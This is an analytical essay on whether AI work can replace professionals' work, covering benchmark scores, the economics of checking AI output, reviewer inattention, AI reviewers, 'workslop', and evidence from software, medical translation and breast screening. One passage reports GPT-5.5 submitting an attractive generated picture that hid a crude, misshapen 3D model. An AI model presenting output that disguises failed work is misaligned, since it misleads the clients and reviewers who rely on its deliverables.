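The kind of work tested explains much of the difference in results. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index is limited to projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, so it is weighted towards 3D models, video, audio and design, where AI models have been weaker. Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of work. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower on GDPval-AA (1830 points to 1866, a difference within the margin of error).

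One bad part can also make a whole freelance project fail. If a project has ten parts and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. This can't fully explain the failures, though. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time people needed for a project increased, whereas this explanation predicts that longer projects would fail more often. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

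The graders also answer different questions. In GDPval, they decide which deliverable they prefer, so the AI's work can win even if a client would reject it, as long as the professional's work is worse. In the Remote Labor Index, they decide whether a client would accept the AI's work, and they compare it with work a client has already paid for.

In the Remote Labor Index, an AI's work counts as accepted only if it is at least as good as the freelancer's. A rougher logo counts as a failure even if a client would happily take it for a tenth of the price. A manager with a lower standard could use more of the output than the score suggests.

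### How serious the failures are

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which experts had preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or advised someone to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. Nearly half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the remaining 23% the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's.

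GPT-5, a model from 2025, lost about 61% of its comparisons with professionals' work. About 18% of all its deliverables lost and were unfit for use, and about 1.8% lost and would have been catastrophic. A manager who required work at least as good as the professional's could have used about 39% of GPT-5's output, while one who required only usable work could have used about 82%. This difference helps to explain how a manager and a professional can disagree about whether the same AI output is good enough.

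The 82% is probably too high, since it assumes that the graders noticed every serious error and that the winning deliverables had none. No one rated the professionals' deliverables for severity, so we can't compare the one in 55 with a human rate.

A win rate gives every loss the same weight, whether the cause is an ugly table or a ruinous mistake. Suppose a firm tests two AI models on 100 memos each and compares every memo with a professional's. An ordinary loss costs the firm $200 more than using the professional's memo, because the AI's memo is less useful, and a disastrous loss costs $50,000 more. Model A wins or ties 80 times, has 19 ordinary losses and causes one disaster. Model B wins or ties 60 times and has 40 ordinary losses. The disaster lowers A's score by one percentage point, but it raises the total cost of A's losses to $53,800, compared with $8,000 for B.

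### What a manager can infer from the scores

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed these benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI, expect AI that scores higher to be more useful. But they do not think even a near-perfect score would mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results, much as programmers already do.

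Their main reason is that someone has already done part of the work before the AI starts. In both benchmarks the AI gets one complete set of instructions, so it doesn't have to ask the client what they meant or know the company's policies. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, in-house software or talking to other people. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data.

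APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, requires AI to find the relevant files among unrelated ones. It covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take people only about two hours. The unrelated files may be one reason for the low score, but the test's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

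Later tests on Epoch AI's own work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the output to the standards they expect of people. The models had to gather the context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, but these tasks are closer to what a manager would assign.

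A high GDPval score is a good reason for a manager to run a trial if their staff already write full briefs for documents and spreadsheets. The score can't replace the trial, because the public set has only five tasks for each occupation, far too few to estimate how often a model makes a serious mistake in, say, tax work.

The scores are an even poorer guide to savings. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a professional's deliverable at $361 and found that GPT-5's was 474 times cheaper. But they estimated that if an expert reviews the AI's version, at an average cost of $86, and does the task from scratch whenever that version isn't good enough, a firm would pay about $307 per task, a saving of 15%. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the firm would have lost money.

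Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimate excludes the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If reviewers missed one in ten of GPT-5's catastrophic deliverables, and each one they missed cost the firm about $30,000, the $54 saving would be gone. But the estimate also assumes that the professional's own work needs no review and is always good enough, which biases the comparison against the AI.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of acceptable work on the Remote Labor Index. A firm that spent the full $150 on every project with Fable 5 would have paid about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. It would also have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable results. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending per project comes to about $363 for each acceptable result.

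### Why a threshold goes out of date

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham rightly called the top scores on the Remote Labor Index very low, and they expected the index to outlast the other two benchmarks. Nine months later, the top score was ten times as high. A design studio that tested AI on its own projects in late 2025 and decided against using it may well have been right, but the results of that test were no longer much use by the end of 2026.

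The studio's clients may want the same quality as before, but how often AI reaches it, and at what price, has changed. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it as faster and cheaper. A firm that reviews its AI rules once a year could therefore be several models behind.

Cut-off scores can go out of date as well. Because human grading is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and set its cut-off so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A firm that used such a judge to decide what to send to clients would have checked work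 accurately with the earlier models, but would have accepted two or three times as much as it should after changing only the model.

The newer models' failures can also be harder to see. For a project that included a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room, made with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but an evaluator had to open the 3D file to see this. An evaluator using a checklist written for the failures of 2025, such as missing files and videos that stopped early, would have missed the problem.

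## Why checking AI output misses errors

A firm can use AI drafts that are often wrong if somebody catches the mistakes in time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about the people who run automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such checking is difficult. Designers automate a plant partly because operators make mistakes, and they leave the operators whatever they couldn't automate. The operators then mainly watch the machinery and take over when it fails. When almost nothing happens, people's attention drifts within about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer practise, often in unusual situations that call for the most skill.

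Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer is used because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

A manager reading an AI report is in a similar position but has no alarms to help, because a wrong figure looks the same as a right one. But a report is less urgent than an overheating plant, and a reviewer with enough time could look up every figure.

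### When checking costs more than drafting

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that reviewers' time will be the main limit on what firms can safely do with AI. They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplest version of their model:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with the knowledge the AI can draw on. The reviewer's wage is w, the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right is t, and the reviewer's experience is S. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task but does not change the cost of verifying it. Verification gets cheaper only if errors become clear sooner, reviewers gain experience or their wages fall.

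A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a person. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two limits divide work into four zones:

| | Firm can afford to check | Firm can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

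As K grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. A short piece of code is in the safe zone because a programmer can see within seconds whether it works, whereas a corporate strategy is in the Runaway Risk Zone because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good.

Firms have a reason to use AI even in the Runaway Risk Zone, because their clients may bear most of the harm from errors. If a firm pays for only a quarter of the harm, a $100 check that prevents $300 of expected harm saves the firm just $75. As the firm's share approaches zero, so does the amount it is willing to spend on checking. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use, which gives each firm another reason to leave the checking to others.

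Hiring more experienced reviewers may not help. If someone with four times the experience checks a report in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much an hour, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to gain that experience as AI takes over beginners' work.

The model is not based on data, and its most pessimistic predictions depend on verification continuing to require human time. That assumption is partly true by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a program's tests, Catalini and colleagues count it as automated work, so "verification" always means the part left to people. They also calculate the cost of verification by multiplying the reviewer's wage by the full time until the outcome is known, reasoning that whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. On that assumption, a ten-year contract is extremely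 expensive to check, although a lawyer could read it for bad clauses in an afternoon.

Some hard tasks are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues note that people can confirm a mathematical proof is correct without knowing how the AI found it.

For ordinary office work, human time seems to be a limit so far. In the GDPval benchmark, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if a person reviews every deliverable at that pace, even an instant, error-free AI can make the work only 3.7 times as fast. A firm that wants to go faster has to speed up its reviews or skip some of them.

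### Why better AI can make people check less

In a US survey from May 2025, about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Checking could mean looking up every fact or glancing at one answer in ten.

In an early experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI affects the effort people make. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, and gave some of them recommendations from a better AI than others. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the information they got, according to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Recruiters with the worse AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard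 D3's summary. Among those with the better AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026).

Dell'Acqua argues that the more often the AI is right, the less a recruiter gains by looking closely. The recruiter and the AI together can therefore do worse when the AI gets better.

Accepting the AI's choice is sometimes right, though. If the AI judges applicants better than the recruiter does, a recruiter who always agrees with it will do better than one who often overrules it wrongly. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Inattention does harm when the AI makes a mistake that the person would otherwise have caught.

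That seems to have happened in a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and other researchers, who gave consultants OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. The researchers also chose one problem that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, describes it as a tricky statistical issue combined with misleading data. Lijo gives the results for that problem:

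| Consultants had | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who had learned something about prompting worked fastest and were wrong most often. Lijo calculated that GPT-4 saved time on this problem only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes.

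GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how often AI would give consultants a wrong answer today. The figures also don't show why the consultants missed the errors. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or seen little reason to check carefully when no real client would suffer.

Lijo's own model shows how much a sensible reviewer should check. Suppose that a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Each further minute of checking then has a one in five chance, roughly, of finding a fault that is still there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as the chance that a fault remains is above 5/590, or 0.85%. If q is the share of drafts with a fault, the reviewer should stop after

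5 × ln(q / 0.0085) minutes

which is about 18 minutes when 30% of drafts have a fault and 6 minutes when 3% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the reports go out with a fault. The better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer spends the whole improvement on checking less. The final reports get better only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then the reviewer should not be checking at all.

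A reviewer who believes that 3% of the drafts are wrong when the true figure is 30% will stop checking after 6 minutes and let 8.5% of the reports through with a fault. This saves 12 minutes of checking per report, but the extra faults turn that saving into a net loss of about 33 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing that the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is, loses only 7 minutes per report.

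Checking also does no good if the reviewer finds a fault but accepts the work anyway. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* often used AI output they thought was worse than what they could have produced themselves.

### Using AI to check AI

A firm short of reviewers can have one AI model check another's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because similar models have similar blind spots. They include a large penalty for shared errors in their analysis but don't measure it.

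Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, provides a rough measurement. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them between March and June 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Because different systems caught different errors, adding a second or third model is well worth the price, since GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. All eleven missed seven of the 100, whereas they would have missed only about one in 6,500 if each system had missed errors independently of the others.

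All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the possibility that some results were missing. A reviewer can check a wrong figure against its source, but has nothing on the page to check when a statement is missing.

If an AI can't open one of the files it was meant to use and doesn't say so in its draft, someone reading the finished report can't tell that the file wasn't used. A manager can ask for a list of every file the AI used and compare it with the files it was supposed to use, which is easier than looking for gaps in the report.

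AI review still takes human time. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in the ten papers, but it made 512 comments in total. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, but an author or editor would have to. Some would probably be wrong, because in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists found that AI reviewers had misquoted papers and overlooked information in the supplementary files.

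AI reviewers can also trust a draft too much. Lijo gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 forty short draft briefs containing figures from company accounts. Twelve of the briefs had a wrong figure. The model could look up the true figures one line at a time, and its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. When Lijo told it that 30% of the briefs were wrong, which was true, it caught every error. When he told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors.

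The reviewer could find the errors, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. It was also following its instructions sensibly. At a 3% error rate, looking up all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes and save an expected 18. The problem was the error rate it had received, and a warning to treat that rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 further reviews, Claude described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. A firm that tells an AI reviewer how reliable its drafts are should therefore measure their reliability first, or not mention it.

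But review can also waste money. Lijo had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 140 briefs, and none contained an error. On a set of 20 briefs, neither Haiku with an AI reviewer nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone let an error through, but Haiku with the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

An AI judge can change how people work even before it grades anything. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes a November 2024 experiment in which 208 online workers each wrote captions for 20 pictures. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and told the rest that a person would. A caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. Grading everything cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with three graduate students, which gives firms a clear reason to choose the AI judge.

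Workers who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average instead of 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds instead of 94). When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, they found that both human and AI graders gave these workers lower marks, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. The difference is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the longer captions were worse overall. The workers were also almost twice as likely to paste in text, a sign that they had used another tool such as a chatbot. Outside help doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with it tended to be better.

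Writing picture captions was a simple task with a small reward, and professionals may behave differently when their reputation is at stake. Even so, a firm that tests an AI judge on work written for human readers may find that people change their work once they know an AI is grading it.

### Checking that falls to colleagues

If the person using the AI doesn't check its output, the recipient has to. The best-known figures on this come from a September 2025 survey of full-time desk workers in the United States by BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. The survey had 1,150 respondents, though the main text of BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the number as 1,004. Forty percent believed they had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop. Managers received it more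 often than other staff (54% compared with 38.5%).

Recipients of workslop said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each case. The researchers used these times and the workers' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 employees. These figures match only if the $186 applies just to employees who receive workslop, since the total would be $22 million a year if all 10,000 lost that much. Averaged over the whole workforce, $9 million a year is about $75 per employee per month.

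The headline cost of workslop also includes time that people would have spent anyway. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each case takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If so, only 18% of the 111 minutes spent on each case is extra, and the cost falls from $186 to about $34 a month for each affected employee, and from $9 million to about $1.6 million a year for the organisation. The organisation may even gain time, since a sender who saved half an hour by using AI saved more than the recipient lost.

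BetterUp words the comparison differently, saying the work takes 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done it themselves. This could mean that the recipient spends 111 minutes on something the sender could have done in 91. If so, the organisation loses 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent with the AI, and that total is probably still much less than two hours.

All these times are recipients' estimates, and recipients can't always tell whether a bad document came from AI. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees were writing poor memos and slides long before they had AI. The dollar figures also leave out damage to working relationships, which may matter more than 20 minutes. Of workslop recipients, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy afterwards, and nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

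A preprint, *Workslop*, has very similar results from 962 American desk workers and may draw on some of the same people. It found that 38% had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. If only 18% of that time is extra, as Liebscher's figure implies, the real loss is about 37 minutes a month. People were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say in how they used it, or worked for an organisation that encouraged its use.

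Evidence from a single company suggests that checking falls most heavily on senior staff. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. Of the 299 employees who answered the relevant question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff.

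In the same survey, technical staff typically said their own coding agents saved them about ten hours a week. If both estimates are right, the time spent on colleagues' AI material offsets only a small part of that gain. But people are poor judges of the time AI saves them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

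Recipients would know better what to check if senders told them which parts an AI had written. But senders have a reason not to say so, because studies cited by Choudhuri and colleagues found that people who disclose their AI use are seen as less trustworthy and less competent. A colleague who doesn't know that an AI wrote the footnotes may check them as lightly as if a careful person had written them.

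## What happened to quality where AI took over professional work

Where AI has taken over professionals' work, quality has fallen in some fields and risen in others. It should have fallen in all of them if reviewers miss errors as easily as these experiments suggest. Results vary widely across open-source software, hospital translation and breast screening.

| | Open-source software | Hospital translation | Breast screening |
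|---|---|---|---|
| What AI replaced | Some of the programmers' coding | The whole translation | One of two radiologists on most scans |
| Who still checked | The project's developers, some more than others | Nobody | At least one radiologist |
| Measure of quality | Warnings and complexity, counted by a program | Errors found by other translators | Cancers found at screening and in the following two years |
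| Duration | About six months after adoption | A single test | Two years |
| Comparison | Similar projects without the tool | Professional translations of the same text | Two radiologists without AI |
| Result | More warnings, more complex code | As accurate in Spanish, much worse in three other languages | More cancers found, no more false alarms |

### Software

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once, run tests and fix what fails. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by a settings file that Cursor users can store with their code, and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date.

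To estimate what would have happened without Cursor, the researchers matched the projects that adopted it with 1,380 that never did. The matched projects used the same main programming language and had been about as active over the previous six months. The researchers then compared how much each group changed. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 120 in the matched projects and from 100 to 156 in the Cursor projects, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a 30% rise (156/120 = 1.3).

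The warnings come from SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it and flags possible bugs, security holes and hard-to-maintain code. It also scores the code's cognitive complexity, which is how hard the code is for a person to follow.

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings were 30% higher on average after adoption and complexity 42% higher, and both stayed high.

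More code usually means more warnings, whether a person or an AI writes it. When He and colleagues controlled for the growth of each project's code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. Much of the apparent decline in quality therefore came from projects getting bigger, which isn't a real decline if the extra code is useful.

Complex code slows down later work, but that probably doesn't explain why the speed gain vanished so quickly. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Work on a project did go faster in months when its developers were still updating their Cursor settings. The effects on quality were larger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work, which makes it more likely that Cursor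 caused those effects.

The matched projects may have used ChatGPT or other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with normal practice at the time and can't show AI's overall effect on quality.

Newer coding agents come closer to replacing programmers, because they write a complete change and submit it for a person to approve. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used much the same method as the Cursor study on 518 projects that adopted agents, mostly in mid-2025. It separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those with no sign of one.

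| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects that had not used an AI editor before, lines added were still well above the expected level after six months, so the speed gain lasted longer than Cursor's. In projects that had used one, the code became more complex, with no measurable gain in speed. But that code was already more complex than expected two months before agents first contributed, so the agents can't have caused all of the rise.

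Agarwal, He and Vasilescu cite a study in which open-source maintainers accepted 84% of 567 changes written by the AI agent Claude Code. A reviewer can usually tell whether a change works, but the problems caused by complexity appear only when somebody has to modify the code months later.

To find out why some of the same projects did better than others, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, checked whether each project stored instructions for AI tools with its code, such as coding standards or rules about what an agent must never do. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and 27% in those with them, while warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. The projects with instructions also added more code, so their smaller increases can't be explained by their adding less of it.

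Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the apparent benefit of written instructions as a hypothesis to test. Teams that write instructions may be more careful in other ways too, and some may have added the files only after they adopted agents. The gap could also be chance, since the two complexity estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors if they are treated as independent. If instructions do help, they would probably take little work to maintain. In a separate sample of company projects, about three-quarters of the files had never changed after they were added.

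None of these three studies counted the bugs that users encountered. SonarQube doesn't flag tidy code that calculates tax wrongly, and some of its warnings are false alarms. He et al. add that complexity scores were designed for code written by people. If agents also do the maintenance, code that people find hard to follow may be less of a problem than it used to be.

Open-source projects also differ from companies. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, and a company with mandatory reviews and dedicated testers might catch more problems. The data end in August 2025 for Cursor and November 2025 for agents, and agents have improved a great deal since.

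### Translation

Translators have worked with machine drafts longer than programmers have. In post-editing, a machine translates the text and a translator corrects the result. Post-editing is substitution if the translator only fixes mistakes, and closer to assistance if they rewrite half the text.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on a late 2025 survey of Quebec's professional association of translators. Of its roughly 2,750 members, 175 completed the survey and others answered parts of it. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. The paper also cites a British survey in which the shift was far from complete, with post-editing making up 23.5% of translators' work on average.

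Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 84% of one group of language companies had clients who asked for human editing of AI-generated text in the past year. Among survey respondents who used machine translation or language models, 90% to 98% did at least some post-editing, which can mean anything from a quick skim to a complete rewrite.

Pay affects how thorough this work can be. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland and found falling rates and less work because of AI, although the translators were still fairly satisfied with their profession. In the British survey, translators who did more post-editing thought their pay was less fair.

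Suppose a translator earns 20 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, which comes to $60 an hour. If post-editing a machine draft pays 10 cents a word, the translator has to edit 600 words an hour to earn the same. That leaves six seconds a word to read the original, compare it with the draft and correct it. The lower rate is based on the draft being good, so it leaves the translator no time to check whether it is.

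None of these surveys measured quality, but a study at Seattle Children's Hospital did. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with a Microsoft translation model on 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to families when their child went home. Both translated the instructions into four languages. Other translators graded the results in 148 short sections, without knowing which came from the machine.

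They looked for errors that could affect a patient's care. In one example, "feeding tube" became "test tube" in an instruction for parents to check that the tube was in the right place. In another, a warning about altered sensation after surgery became a warning about altered "poetry".

| Language | Professional: sections with such an error | AI: sections with such an error | Share of the AI's faulty sections a reviewer must fix to match the professional |
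|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | None |
| Simplified Chinese | 20% | 52% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 67% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the error counts and assumes that the reviewer introduces no new errors. By this measure, AI could replace the translator of Spanish instructions without loss of quality. In Somali, a reviewer would have to fix nearly everything and might as well translate from scratch.

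Even in Spanish, its best language, the AI translated less fluently than the professional.

The test may understate what AI could do. The hospital chose a specialised translation model partly because it feared that a large language model would make things up. But *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors when translating instructions into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. Those instructions were written for the study and may have been easier to translate than the ones the Seattle families received.

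In Chinese, 59% of the complete sets of instructions translated by professional translators contained at least one error that could affect care, compared with 88% of the AI's. Professional translation usually takes several days, so the practical alternative to machine translation may be instructions in English.

US rules require a person to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential, so a hospital shouldn't hand out unchecked Somali instructions. But the Seattle study doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch. Its graders rated the likely effects of the errors, and nobody followed the patients to see whether any were harmed.

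For fiction, the best method depends on the reader and on what counts as quality. In *To be or not to be*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral gave 223 people a Kurt Vonnegut story translated by a person, by a machine, or by a machine with post-editing. Catalan readers found the human translation more engaging and enjoyable, while Dutch readers preferred the post-edited one. In the experiment reported in *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?*, students were more creative when they translated from scratch but made fewer errors when they post-edited. A publisher who counted only errors would choose post-editing and might not notice that the prose was duller.

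Publishers have so far accepted AI mainly for cheap popular fiction. The French literary translators' association said in December 2025 that dozens of regular translators for the romance publisher Harlequin had learned by phone that their current contracts would be their last (ATLF 2025). An agency would machine-translate the novels and hire freelancers to correct the translations.

Harlequin's French owner told Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was running tests, that the agency used experienced translators, and that no series relied on machine translation alone. It also said sales were falling and it wanted to keep the price of its Azur series at €4.99. Neither side's statement included evidence about the quality of the translations.

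The Dutch publisher VBK limited AI translation to commercial fiction, with the author's permission and one round of editing, according to Latin American Literature Today (2025). Publishers Weekly reports that Amazon offers AI translation to self-published authors. Many of them could never have paid a translator, so without AI their books would often not be translated at all.

In Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, a translator in Switzerland says that machines now translate the easy texts and people translate the difficult ones. If so, quality is harder to compare, because professionals' error rates could rise even though they work as well as before, and machine translation could look better than it is. A fair comparison requires people and machines to translate the same texts, as they did in Seattle.

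### Breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AI thus replaced the second reader on most scans, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

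The trial could use interval cancers to detect many errors that nobody had noticed at screening. These are cancers diagnosed after a scan that looked clear, either before the woman's next screening or within two years of her final one. Radiologists missed some of them on the original scan, while others grew later.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
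| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer reports. On average, a scan needed about 1.1 readings instead of two.

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and the result only just meets that standard. AI may have reduced the number of missed cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

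The rise in sensitivity was significant and came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. The rest might have surfaced at a later screening, in which case finding them early could help. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without benefiting anyone.

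*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the more hopeful explanation because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but two years is too short to show how many deaths the earlier diagnoses will prevent.

Finding more cancers could also mean more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's interim results, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of the women screened with AI support and 2.0% of those screened without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

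A better AI model doesn't necessarily find more of the cancers that people miss. The study that describes the trial's scoring also compared an older and a newer model on past scans. The newer model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers found at screening would have wrongly expected it to do better on interval cancers too.

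### Writing and business services

The available workplace figures for writing measure demand rather than quality. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on online labour markets, found that demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20% to 50%.

Clients who can judge writing may have found AI good enough for their purposes, while others may have stopped paying for quality they would have wanted if they could recognize it. Demand would fall in both cases, so the demand figures don't show whether the writing got worse. Measuring that would require comparing the text clients now use with what a freelancer would have written for the same job.

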